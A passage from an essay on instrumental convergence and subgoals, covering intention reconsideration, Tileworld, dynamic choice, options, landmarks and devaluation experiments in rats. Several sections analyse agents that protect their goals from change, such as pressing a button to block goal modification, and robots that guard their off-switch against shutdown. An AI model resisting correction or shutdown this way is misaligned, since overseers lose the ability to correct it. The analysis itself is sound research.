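| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, because the deliberation cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | Reconsiders and replaces it as planned | No, because nothing changed |
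| A spare tube of another kind, which is worse | Uses the tube it brought | Yes |
| A spare tube that is slightly better, and comparing them is easy | Uses the tube it brought | No, because a brief comparison would have paid |
| A spare tube that is slightly better, but comparing them would delay important work | Uses the tube it brought | Yes |

A designer can adjust the override but can't eliminate the bad cases, because any change that reduces needless reconsideration increases the risk of missing a better option, and vice versa. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one, though this will sometimes waste time. If one new tube is much like another, Rosie should probably use the one it brought, even if it sometimes misses a better one.

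Bratman and colleagues explain in a footnote why no design could avoid both kinds of mistake. If an agent deliberated about a conflicting option only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, it would have no need to deliberate. It could take the new option whenever it was about to start deliberating.

### Bold and cautious agents on a grid

Whether boldness or caution works better is partly an empirical question. Pollack and Marc Ringuette built Tileworld to study such questions. *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) describes a simulated robot in an unpredictable, changing environment, and experimenters can adjust both. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend largely on the environment.

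David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). Their agent moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by reaching holes, which appear at random, before they vanish. Kinny and Georgeff measured the agent's score as a share of the points available. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long the agent took to make a plan, and how often it reconsidered. The boldest agents finished each plan before making another, while the most cautious reconsidered at every opportunity.

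Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time rethinking plans that were still good. Cautious agents noticed sooner that a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared, so they did better when the world changed quickly. Kinny and Georgeff also found that performance depended on how much information the agent had and how likely its actions were to work.

How often an agent should replan depends on both how fast the world changes and how long planning takes. Suppose a hole is twelve steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 14 units. The cautious agent plans before each step and arrives after 36. If the hole lasts 20 units, only the bold agent scores.

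If the hole instead vanishes after three units, just as another appears three steps from the cautious agent, the cautious agent replans and reaches the new hole at time 12. The bold agent reaches the first hole's former location at time 14. If planning took no time, the cautious agent would also match the bold one in the first case, since both would need 12 units.

The most cautious agent is close to a recomputing planner. Its weakness in a slow world comes entirely from the time it spends planning. A faster computer reduces that time, but harder problems increase it again, so these experiments don't show that better agents will store more of their plans. An agent can also avoid both extremes by keeping its plan until something specific happens, such as the disappearance of the hole it was heading for. The filter override works this way.

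The experiments don't count against the convergence argument for recomputing planners either. Bold and cautious agents both head for holes, and if they had batteries, both could recognize that recharging would help them reach more holes. The experiments do show that an agent under time pressure can have a good reason to store intentions, even if it would never need them with unlimited time.

### Depending on one's later choices

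A recomputing planner has no stored plan, so it has to rely on its later choices. Entering the workshop is a good way to reach room B only if the enumerator will choose door B once inside. It usually will, because the rest of the sequence that was best at the start will still be best later if the enumerator's goal stays the same and its map is correct.

This can fail when an agent's preferences shift over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who wants to save for retirement but prefers another small indulgence whenever they could save. Each choice follows the person's preference at the time, but together the choices leave them with a life they didn't want.

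In *Sophisticated present bias*, Collins describes an agent that can have $100 next week or $110 in two weeks. The agent multiplies the value of anything that isn't immediate by 0.95, and then by another 0.95 for each week of delay. Today the $100 is worth 90.25 to the agent and the $110 is worth 94.31, so it prefers to wait for the $110. A week later the $100 is immediate and worth 100, while the $110 is worth only 99.28. If the agent is free to change its mind, it now takes the $100.

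We can add an offer to the example. For $2 today, the agent can lock in the $110. Three kinds of agent will respond differently:

- A *naive* agent assumes that it will follow its present plan. It sees no need to pay, plans to wait, and takes the $100 when the time comes.
- A *sophisticated* agent reasons backward from its last choice. It predicts that it will take the $100 unless something prevents it. Locking in the $110 is worth 94.31 − 2 = 92.31 to it today, which is more than 90.25, so it pays.
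- A *resolute* agent decides to wait and then does so, although it would prefer the $100 by then. It gets the $110 without paying.

The sophisticated agent does worse when it cannot bind its later self. Someone may prefer at every moment to watch one episode of a series rather than none, but would also rather watch none than two. If they expect to go on to a second episode after the first, they will watch none.

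A recomputing planner can be naive or sophisticated, depending on whether its world model correctly predicts its own later choices. It can't be resolute in the ordinary way, because it keeps no resolution. It could get the same result by remembering its original situation and working out at each step which plan would have been best to adopt then, but it would no longer be choosing by its present preferences alone.

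The philosopher Edward McClennen defends resolute choice with a version of Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Bratman discusses. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon and are capable of carrying out that intention. The toxin would make you ill but wouldn't kill you. If you qualify, you are paid in the morning, before you would have to drink. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, because whether you get the money will already be settled. If you know that you will therefore refuse, you can't form that intention at midnight, so you won't be paid. McClennen recommends a policy of sticking to one's plans, since people who really have such a policy get the money.

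Bratman thinks this goes too far. In the afternoon you can see that drinking would only make you ill, so you have to reconsider. But he suspects that the answer may be different for someone designing a machine. The designer can build in whichever strategy works best in the long run, even if it sometimes makes the machine carry out a plan that no longer benefits it. The machine doesn't have to justify both the strategy and the particular action to itself, as a reflective person does.

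Recomputing a plan can cause trouble even when the agent's preferences stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Broome about Abraham, whom God has ordered to sacrifice his son Isaac. If obeying God and saving Isaac are so different in value that neither is better and they aren't equal, Abraham might reasonably set out, and just as reasonably turn back at the foot of the mountain. Yet turning back is worse than never having set out, because by then he has damaged his son's trust. Abraham would avoid this outcome if he treated his first decision as settled, though that would mean killing Isaac. The problem can't arise for an agent that scores every outcome on a single scale.

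### Does an agent have to keep its goal?

The most drastic change in an agent's preferences is a change of its final goal. Suppose someone will change the enumerator's goal from room B to room A as soon as it enters the workshop, unless it first presses a button beside the entrance. A naive enumerator ignores the button, enters, and ends up in A. A sophisticated enumerator predicts that it would end up in A if it ignored the button. Ending in A scores 0 and ending in B scores 1 by its present goal, so it presses the button.

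An agent can protect its goal without storing that as a subgoal. It only needs a world model that includes the button and its own later choice. The bias Gallow found towards keeping desires comes from the same kind of comparison.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish *means-rationality* (taking suitable means to one's ends) from *ends-rationality* (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to cover agents with any final goal, however pointless. Its supporters therefore have to show that an agent who abandons a goal fails to take suitable means to its ends, and they can't appeal to the goal having been worth keeping.

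Southan and colleagues use the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and Marian will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all the first day and doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants to paint the wall, so she stops. She doesn't seem to have been irrational at any time. On the first day she did what her goal required that day, and by the second she no longer had the goal, so she couldn't fail to take a means to it.

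This argument looks natural on the wide-scope reading of means-end coherence, because Marian can then comply on the second day by no longer intending the end.

Critics reply that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall, and she knows she won't finish it unless she keeps the goal. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to an end she has, and she doesn't take it.

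Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that agents normally mustn't deprive themselves of means they will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. Marian fails to finish the wall only after she has stopped wanting to finish it, so she never fails at a goal she has at the time.

This answer doesn't fully meet the objection. An agent is means-irrational if it fails to take a necessary means, whether or not the end has already failed. If Marian sold her only paintbrush on the first day, she would be irrational when she sold it, not when she reached for it the next morning. Southan and colleagues need a reason to treat the goal differently from the brush, and the fact that Marian won't mind later isn't obviously one. On the first day she is deciding whether the wall will be blue, and she cares about that when she decides.

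Some of the disagreement is about what a goal is. Let V₀ be the value that an agent's present goal gives to a state of the world, and let Vₜ be the value given by whatever goal the agent will have at time t. If sₜ is the state of the world at that time, an agent could add up the future in two ways:

by its present goal: V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

by its goal at each time: V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

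Suppose a machine can either make ten paperclips a day for ten days, or make ten on the first day and then change its goal to baking cakes, which it can do at the same rate. If it judges all ten days by its present goal, keeping the goal scores 100 and changing it scores 10. If it judges each day by the goal it has that day, both options score 100, so it has no reason to prefer either. A machine that judges this way would score even higher by adopting a goal that is trivially easy to satisfy. A machine that considers only the first day would also be indifferent between paperclips and cakes, since it makes ten paperclips that day either way.

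The planners that Omohundro and Bostrom describe add up the future in the first way, as do the enumerator and the coffee robot. They will usually protect their goals, whether or not failing to do so would be irrational. Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. Their argument matters more for agents whose goals are like Bratman's intentions, which commit an agent to doing something only for as long as it has the intention. Someone who intends to learn the piano may lose interest without breaking a commitment. If an AI system's goals were like this, we couldn't infer from means-rationality alone that it would resist having them changed.

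An agent that judges by its present goal will sometimes give that goal up. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip maximizer considering whether to switch its goal to preserving ecosystems. It judges each goal by how many paperclips would result, which normally favors keeping its present one. But if a more powerful AI kidnaps it and orders it to switch, it should obey if refusing would lead to fewer paperclips than obeying.

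Bostrom lists several similar exceptions. An agent might make honouring its agreements a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they trust it enough to make deals. If others care which goals it has, it might change its goals to please or frustrate them. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. It might also do better to delete part of its goal if that part takes up a lot of memory and is very unlikely to affect any decision.

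The sophisticated enumerator presses the button to keep its final goal of reaching room B. Bostrom's argument covers only final goals, so it gives the enumerator no reason to keep wanting to be in the workshop. If an agent keeps a subgoal for Bratman's reasons, it does so because rethinking takes time and effort, and we should expect it to drop the subgoal more readily as thinking gets easier. Easier thinking doesn't weaken the agent's reason to protect its final goal in the same way, and may make it better at noticing threats to that goal.

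## Why limited planners form subgoals

Bratman's limited agents keep their intentions because rethinking them takes time. Finding a plan can take far longer. The enumerator's method becomes impractical for long tasks, so planners usually break the task into parts. This is the best reason to expect capable agents to have subgoals in practice, even though the convergence argument doesn't require them.

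### The cost of searching without subgoals

Suppose a planner has 10 possible actions at each step and needs 12 steps to reach its goal. There are 10¹², or a trillion, sequences of that length. At a million per second, a computer would need more than eleven days to check them all.

Now suppose the planner knows two states that a good plan passes through, one after the fourth step and one after the eighth. It can plan three trips of four steps separately. Each trip has 10⁴ possible sequences, so the planner has to check only 3 × 10⁴, or 30,000, which takes the same computer a thirtieth of a second. In general, with b actions per step, d steps and k equal parts, the number of sequences falls from bᵈ to k × b^(d/k):

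| Known intermediate states | Parts | Sequences to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One of 12 steps | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 1 | Two of 6 steps | 2,000,000 |
| 2 | Three of 4 steps | 30,000 |
| 3 | Four of 3 steps | 4,000 |
| 5 | Six of 2 steps | 600 |

If each part stays four steps long, a task of 24 steps takes only twice as much work as one of 12, although the number of complete sequences rises from 10¹² to 10²⁴. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* gives assumptions under which breaking up a problem reduces the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. It also reports experiments in domains where those assumptions don't strictly hold.

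The most important assumption in the example is that the planner already knows the two states. Suppose it has to find them by trying every ordered pair from a list of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, there are about a million pairs and 3 × 10¹⁰ sequences to check, still far fewer than the trillion required without subgoals. With 10,000 candidates, there are 3 × 10¹² sequences, three times as many as without subgoals.

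The states must also divide the task fairly evenly. If they come after the second and fourth steps, the last part has eight steps and 10⁸ possible sequences, over 3,000 times as many as in the even split.

Solving a problem in parts also requires that finishing one part not undo another. Korf (1985) gives the example of a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. The solved cube can naturally be described as a set of subgoals, but every method known at the time required the solver to undo some of them after achieving them. Korf's program instead searched for macro-operators, sequences of moves that it could store and use as a single move.

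The trillion is also misleading if many sequences lead to the same places. In a building with 1,000 rooms and ten doors in each, a planner can keep a list of the rooms it has considered and never consider one twice. It will find the shortest route after considering at most 1,000 rooms, without any subgoals. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner prove that a simple search can solve many standard test problems quickly if the goal is a single fact. When the goal consists of several facts, they use the same search to split it into subgoals.

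Subgoals save the most work when the number of states is enormous. This is common because a state includes everything the agent could change. Twenty objects that could each be in ten places have 10²⁰ possible arrangements.

### A payoff beyond the horizon

A planner can also limit its search by looking only a few steps ahead. Imagine that a robot at a junction plans three steps ahead and takes the route with the most coins. On the left, every step earns one coin. On the right, the only items are a key at the second step and a locked chest with 20 coins at the fifth. Over the next three steps, going left earns 3 coins and going right earns none, so the robot goes left. If it had looked five steps ahead, it would have compared 5 coins with 20 and gone right.

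The robot may have a perfect map that shows both the key and the chest. It misses the chest because its search stops too early.

The robot could make up for this by storing a value for the key. If it values holding the key at the end of a plan at 15 coins, going right scores 15 and going left scores 3. Once it has the key, the chest is only three steps away, so the robot can see that opening it earns 20 coins. Deep Blue's values for its pieces served the same purpose. But the stored value has to be roughly right. If opening the chest uses up the key and the robot values the key at 25 coins, it will never open the chest.

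Convergent means such as money, better tools and new skills often require some sacrifice now and bring benefits much later. A planner with a short horizon and no stored values is therefore especially likely to neglect them, even when they would help it greatly. We should expect less convergence from such a planner than from one that looks further ahead or has subgoals.

A planner that knows about the chest can also solve the problem without storing a value. It can reason backward from the chest, find that it needs the key, and get it. The key is then a considered subgoal, which the planner can forget once it has opened the chest.

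Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, combined the two ideas in a program called EMPA that learns to play simple video games. In one of them, the player must push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key that unlocks the exit. EMPA learns the rules, works out subgoals from them, and scores each state that it imagines by adding three rewards:

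V = reward for goals + reward for subgoals + reward for getting closer to either

Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games and then removed parts of its planner. Without either the subgoal rewards or the rewards for getting closer, EMPA failed to solve any level of some games. They explain that a simple look-ahead search rarely finds a plan when the player must reach several subgoals in a particular order before earning anything.

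EMPA calculates its subgoal rewards from its current model of the game. If it learned that the exit was open all along, it could stop rewarding itself for reaching the key. A subgoal can therefore guide a short-sighted search without keeping its value after the model changes.

### Facts that no plan can avoid

Some tasks have natural subgoals because every solution must pass through them. In *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011) call these subgoals *landmarks*. In their framework, a task consists of facts that are true at the start, facts that must be true at the end, and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions and makes some facts true and others false. A fact is a landmark if it is true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal, counting the start and the end.

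In Hoffmann and colleagues' example, a robot hand moves toy blocks one at a time. Block D is on top of block C, and the goal is to have C on A and B on D. "Nothing is on C" is a landmark, although it isn't part of the goal, because the hand can't pick up C until it has removed D. A planner might start by putting B on D, since that achieves half the goal immediately, but it would then have to take B off again to get at C. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore also try to find a sensible order for the landmarks.

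A program can find many landmarks by working backward from the goal. To put C on A, the hand must be holding C. It can pick up C only if nothing is on C. The first action that can clear C is lifting D, which requires nothing to be on D. In general, if all the actions that could first achieve a landmark share a precondition, that precondition is also a landmark. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes later methods that can also find disjunctive landmarks, which are sets of facts where every plan must achieve at least one fact in the set. For someone travelling to Oxford, the set might consist of being on a train, on a bus or in a taxi.

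Hoffmann and colleagues proved that checking whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Consider a fact that no action can make true. It can't be a landmark if the task has a solution, but if the task has none, every fact counts as a landmark because there is no plan to provide a counterexample. A perfect test for landmarks would therefore also reveal whether any plan exists, which is as hard to determine as planning itself. Practical programs use quick methods that miss some landmarks.

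Even an incomplete list of landmarks can speed up planning. Hoffmann and colleagues gave landmarks one at a time to existing planners as intermediate goals, in eight kinds of task. Two versions of a planner called FF became consistently faster, sometimes dramatically so, while another planner called LPG became faster in about half of the tasks. The plans were usually slightly longer than those made without landmarks.

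A landmark depends only on the task, so it exists whether or not the planner represents it. Being in the workshop is a landmark for any agent that wants to reach room B, even the enumerator, which never singles it out. Finding a landmark therefore shows what an agent must do to succeed, but not whether the agent has a subgoal.

Most convergent means aren't landmarks. Extra money, for example, is rarely necessary for a goal.

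### Storing a way to get there

A landmark gives a planner something to aim for, but the planner still has to find a way to reach it. Reinforcement learning researchers often use *options*, which also store a course of action. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the standard definition in 1999. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, present an option as a triple:

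o = (I, π, β)

- I is the set of states where the agent can start the option.
- π is the option's policy, which chooses actions while the option is running.
- β gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

The classic example is a grid divided into four rooms, with a doorway between each pair of neighbouring rooms. An agent moves one square at a time. For the option "go to the east doorway", I contains every square in the room, π takes the next step of the shortest route, and β is 1 at the doorway and 0 elsewhere. Crossing the building might take twenty steps, but the agent can plan most of the trip by choosing two doorways.

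Options also help with value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states it leads to. With single steps, a reward at the doorway affects the values of squares only one step further away on each pass, so it first affects a square ten steps away on the tenth pass. With the doorway option, it affects the value of every square in the room on the first pass. To use the option this way, the planner needs a model that predicts where the option will end and how much reward it will collect along the way.

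The robot at the junction could use options too. If it had one for fetching the key and another for taking the key to the chest, a plan with two choices would cover all five steps. The robot would then foresee the 20 coins without having to give the key a value of its own.

An agent can store a subgoal as a skill, as a value, or as both. Many methods use a value to train the skill, called an option, for example by giving the option's policy a reward of 1 for reaching a doorway. Klissarov and colleagues distinguish this internal reward from the reward for the task. A separate high-level policy chooses between options and single actions according to the task, so an agent that has learned to reach the doorway may not value being there, and may never use the option if it doesn't help with the task.

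The difference is smaller while an option is running. In the simplest arrangement, the agent follows the option until it ends and only then chooses again, so until that point it acts as if the doorway were its final goal. Other designs let the agent interrupt an option when something better comes up, but it then has to deliberate more often. Bold and cautious agents face the same trade-off on the grid.

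### How agents find options

People can write options by hand, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to discover its own. Many methods search for *bottlenecks*, small regions such as doorways that an agent must pass through to reach larger ones.

Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto published an early method in 2001. It compares successful and unsuccessful trips and looks for states that occur often in the first and rarely in the second. Klissarov and colleagues give its score, called diverse density, as

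DD(s) = [product of P(s) over successful trips] × [product of 1 − P(s) over failed trips]

where P(s) is the share of a trip that the agent spends in state s. Suppose an agent makes three trips of ten squares each, and two of them reach a goal in the next room. The doorway appears once in each successful trip and never in the failed one, so it scores 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01. A square near the start appears twice in each successful trip and eight times in the failed one, so it scores 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. A second failure just like the first would reduce the starting square's score to 0.0016 and leave the doorway's unchanged. The agent would then create an option for reaching the doorway.

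This method can't help an agent to solve a problem for the first time, because it needs several successes to work with. An alternative is to draw a network of all the states, with a link wherever one action leads from one state to another, and look for bottlenecks in the network. Özgür Şimşek and Barto proposed a method of this kind in 2008, using a measure called *betweenness*:

b(v) = Σ w(s, t) × σ(s, t, v) / σ(s, t)

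Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ(s, t, v) is how many of them pass through v. The sum covers all pairs of other states. The weight w(s, t) is 1 in the ordinary version, while Şimşek and Barto set it to the reward the agent expects to collect on the way from s to t.

In the building with one-way doors, the workshop lies on the only path from the start to each of rooms A, B and C, so its ordinary betweenness is 3. The corridor lies only on the path from the start to D, so its ordinary betweenness is 1.

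Listing every state is impossible in a large environment. *Spectral* methods instead calculate functions that reflect how the states connect. One such function changes slowly within a well-connected region and quickly at a bottleneck. If f is one of these functions, rewarding an option by f(s′) − f(s) for moving from state s to state s′ encourages the agent to travel from one region to another. Neural networks can approximate the functions without listing every state. Klissarov and colleagues report that researchers have used these methods to find options in three-dimensional navigation and in Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. Other recent methods extract skills from recorded behaviour or use large language models to suggest them.

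None of these measures is a direct calculation of how much planning an option will save. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) therefore look for the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of passes. They mainly consider options that start in one particular state and end in another. Without a restriction like this, the best option would be a complete solution to the task.

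They proved that finding the smallest set of options is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses a problem much like placing as few fire stations as possible so that every house has one nearby. The houses correspond to states, and each station to an option that runs from one state to the goal. A house has a station nearby if value iteration can find that state's value in time. Finding the smallest set remains NP-hard if the options have to serve a range of tasks.

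Even an approximate answer is hard to compute. If each action has a predictable outcome, an efficient algorithm can find a set that is larger than necessary by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. If outcomes involve chance, then under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can in general do much better than including every candidate. Jinnai and colleagues recommend their approximation algorithms only as a benchmark for faster methods, because running them takes more computation than solving the original task.

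The hardness result applies to finding the best possible set of subgoals for the worst possible tasks. Searching for subgoals may still be worthwhile, since a simpler method may often find a good enough set. But the estimate of how much search subgoals save leaves out the computation needed to find them, which can be large. Klissarov and colleagues likewise warn that discovering options can take more experience and computation than solving a problem without them. An agent can make up for this by reusing the options in many tasks, so we should expect stored subgoals more in agents that perform many varied tasks over a long time than in agents that perform only one.

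### When options get in the way

An optimal policy never needs options, because it can always choose one action at a time. Klissarov and colleagues point out that options can rule out the best behaviour if the agent has to rely on them. They imagine a robot with a fixed skill for opening doors, which saves it from learning how to move every joint. The skill may fail on a sticking door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. A robot that could still choose its own movements might open it.

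Badly chosen options can also slow learning. Klissarov and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Nicholas Jong and others on how such options can lead to very poor exploration. Suppose an agent in the four rooms tries things at random, and half of its choices are options that lead to a doorway. It will keep returning to the doorways and seldom get far into a room. This helps if the reward is in another room, but makes a reward in the far corner of the current room harder to find.

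A subgoal can make a search longer even when it lies on the best route. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compares three methods of searching for a path across a small grid, with and without a subgoal at the midpoint. The subgoal shortens the search for two systematic methods but lengthens it for a random walk, which often reaches the goal without passing through the midpoint. Whether a subgoal is useful therefore depends on how the planner searches as well as on the layout of the world.

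### How people choose subgoals

Correa and colleagues use this idea to explain how people break up tasks. Imagine you want to walk from work to the post office, a trip you rarely make. You know the way to a café where you stop every morning, and it is roughly on the route. Going there first might make the walk slightly longer but much easier to plan.

In their model, a trip from state s to subgoal z has a cost:

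cost(s, z) = expected number of steps + expected time spent planning

A planner picks the sequence of subgoals with the lowest total cost. The best set of subgoals for an environment minimizes the average of this cost over all the trips the planner might have to make. In the model, people use the same set for every trip, so they store the café as a subgoal rather than discovering it afresh each time.

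An earlier theory by Alec Solway and colleagues (2014) is based on reusing solutions instead of saving planning time. It holds that people divide an environment into regions to describe the best routes as briefly as possible, reusing the solution to one part of a trip in other trips. They tested people on three navigation tasks. Correa and colleagues observe that the networks in such studies usually have obvious bottlenecks, which nearly every theory identifies as subgoals, so the results can't show which theory is right.

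They therefore compared the theories on all 11,117 connected networks of eight places and picked 30 at random for an experiment. Of the 952 people who finished it, they analysed the 806 who navigated efficiently enough. Each person learned one network by making 30 trips between places that weren't neighbours, with some shorter trips in between. The places appeared in a random order around a circle, and during a trip the screen showed only the links from the current place. This kept people from reading the answer off a map, although between trips they could look at all the links.

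The participants then planned ten trips. For each, they named a place they would visit on the way and, in a separate question, a place they would set as a subgoal. In the second question they could choose the destination itself if they didn't want a subgoal. The researchers measured how much better each theory predicted the answers than random guessing did. These are the scores for the second question, where higher is better:

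| Theory of how people choose subgoals | Score |
|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 |
| Planning cost, with the best-fitting search method | 5,183 |
| Solway and colleagues' theory | 3,930 |
| Planning cost, with a random walk | 687 |

Betweenness did best, although it ignores planning time. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like it as a shortcut, since it mostly gave the same subgoals as the best-fitting version of their model across the 11,117 networks. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether people are approximating planning time or favour central places for some other reason.

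The answers were also modestly related to behaviour. When several routes were equally short, people had taken one that passed through the subgoal they later named in 75.3% of cases, compared with 70.5% expected from choosing among those routes at random. People who more often declined to name a subgoal also tended to take longer routes, with a correlation of 0.29. This correlation might arise because people who had learned the network better both took shorter routes and were more able to name a subgoal, rather than because having subgoals made them more efficient.

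### Useful subgoals and convergent means

Methods that look for subgoals useful in many tasks resemble the convergence argument, which is about means useful for many goals. Klissarov and colleagues describe bottlenecks as largely independent of the task, because they depend on how states connect rather than where the rewards are. In the building with one-way doors, the two approaches agree, since the workshop has both higher betweenness and more POWER than the corridor.

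The agreement partly depends on the one-way doors. If all the doors opened both ways, the workshop would lie between twelve pairs of other places and the corridor between five. But the workshop's position would give no lasting advantage to an agent that cares enough about the distant future. Such an agent would have almost the same POWER everywhere, because it could always walk to whichever room it liked best.

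These methods can miss self-preservation, a clear example of a convergent means, because they are designed to find states to reach, and a working robot is already switched on. By Hoffmann and colleagues' definition, every fact that is true at the start is trivially a landmark, but this gives the planner nothing to achieve. Betweenness wouldn't pick out the coffee robot's button either, because it is based on the number of steps rather than the risks, and pressing the button adds a step to the shortest path to the coffee.

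Whether these methods pick out resources depends on the resource and on how the agent represents the world. In an example from Klissarov and colleagues, a video game player needs a key to reach other levels, so holding the key is a bottleneck. Money is different because an agent can have it in countless situations. Having $100 in the kitchen and having it in the street are separate states, and each may lie on very few paths even if having money helps on most paths. To discover money as a subgoal, a method would have to group these states together.

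The subgoals an agent stores also depend on its tasks. A robot that only delivers parcels within one building may learn options for its doorways and lifts, which are useful for all its deliveries but for little else. Money would be useful for a far wider range of goals, but the robot has no reason to store it as a subgoal if none of its tasks lets it buy anything. An agent that learns from long and varied tasks in which it can earn and spend money is much more likely to store money as a subgoal.

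## What changes when a subgoal outlives its purpose

An agent that has stored a value for money may stop working out what money is good for. While money stays useful, the agent will behave much like a planner that keeps recomputing money's value. Their behavior starts to differ when money can no longer buy anything the agent wants.

### Four wasted trips

In the earlier example of the building with one-way doors, the workshop leads to rooms A, B and C, and the corridor leads only to D. Suppose room B holds a prize worth 10 and room D holds one worth 4. Two agents, the planner and the cacher, start at the entrance every morning. The planner has a map and works out its route afresh each time. The cacher has no map. It stores a number for each door, based on what it has gained by going through it. After many trips, it has stored a value of 10 for both the workshop door and door B, and 4 for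 the corridor.

Now we permanently empty room B and tell both agents. The planner changes one entry on its map, compares 0 with 4 and takes the corridor. The cacher can't use the news because it has no record of why the workshop door is worth 10, so it has to find out by going there.

Many learning algorithms move a stored value part of the way towards a new estimate:

new value = old value + α × (estimate − old value)

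We can set the learning rate α, which is between 0 and 1, to 1/2. When the cacher goes through door B, its estimate is the prize it finds, which is now 0. When it enters the workshop, it hasn't reached a prize yet, so its estimate is the highest value stored for any door inside.

| Morning | Stored value of the workshop | Stored value of door B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Workshop |
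| 2 | 10 | 5 | Workshop |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | Workshop |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 | Workshop |
| 5 | 3.125 | 0.625 | Corridor |

The first trip doesn't lower the workshop's value, because door B still has its old value of 10 when the cacher walks in. That trip lowers door B's value, and the next one lowers the workshop's. If the corridor had been worth 0, the workshop's value would have kept shrinking without ever reaching 0, and an agent that always picks the option with the highest value would never have stopped going there.

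Stored values can also make an agent too slow to adopt a new means. If we put a prize worth 20 in room D, the planner goes there the same morning. The cacher still has 4 stored for the corridor and won't discover the prize unless it sometimes tries doors at random. Similarly, a coffee robot that nobody has ever tried to switch off may have no stored value for guarding its switch. A planner that hears someone is coming to switch it off can respond at once, while a cacher will carry on as before. Storing subgoals therefore makes an agent slower both to give up old means and to adopt new ones, so it can weaken convergent behaviour as well as strengthen it.

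### Rats that no longer want the food

Psychologists have tested for the same difference in animals. Drummond and Niv (2024) contrast the theories of Edward Tolman and Edward Thorndike. On Tolman's theory, a rat presses a lever because it expects a particular result, so it should press less if it no longer wants that result or if the lever no longer produces it. On Thorndike's theory, reward strengthens the habit of pressing, but the habit includes no information about what the reward was.

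In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them another type that didn't depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food. They created each aversion by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

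Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. If the disgusting food had appeared in the tray, a rat could have learned to stop pressing in the same way as the cacher. Without any food, it could press less only by combining two things it had learned separately: that the lever produced this food, and that the food was now disgusting. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for did press less than the control group. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference wasn't due to one group disliking its food more. The result was the same whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session.

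These rats behaved like the planner, but rats with more training often don't. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) review experiments in which moderately trained rats pressed less after the food lost its value, while extensively trained rats pressed about as much as before. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats had learned which of two levers to press for each signal. The experimenters then gave some of them an aversion to the pellets. While no pellets came, those rats still chose the right lever and pressed it as often as the others. Once the lever delivered pellets again, they pressed less than the others. Like the cacher's habit, theirs lasted until they experienced its result.

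Brain damage can impair one of the two ways of choosing while sparing the other. Daw and colleagues report that rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn the task fairly normally but keep responding to changes in the food's value however long they train. With damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, even moderately trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. This is good evidence that the same lever press can come from different processes, which an observer couldn't tell apart while the rat still liked the food.

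A rat can also plan a route and still rely on an outdated value for what lies at the end of it. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and gave them a single session with sugar water as the reward. Eight rats received the injection immediately afterwards, and another eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. The next day, without any reward, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the other group, but the first action just as often.

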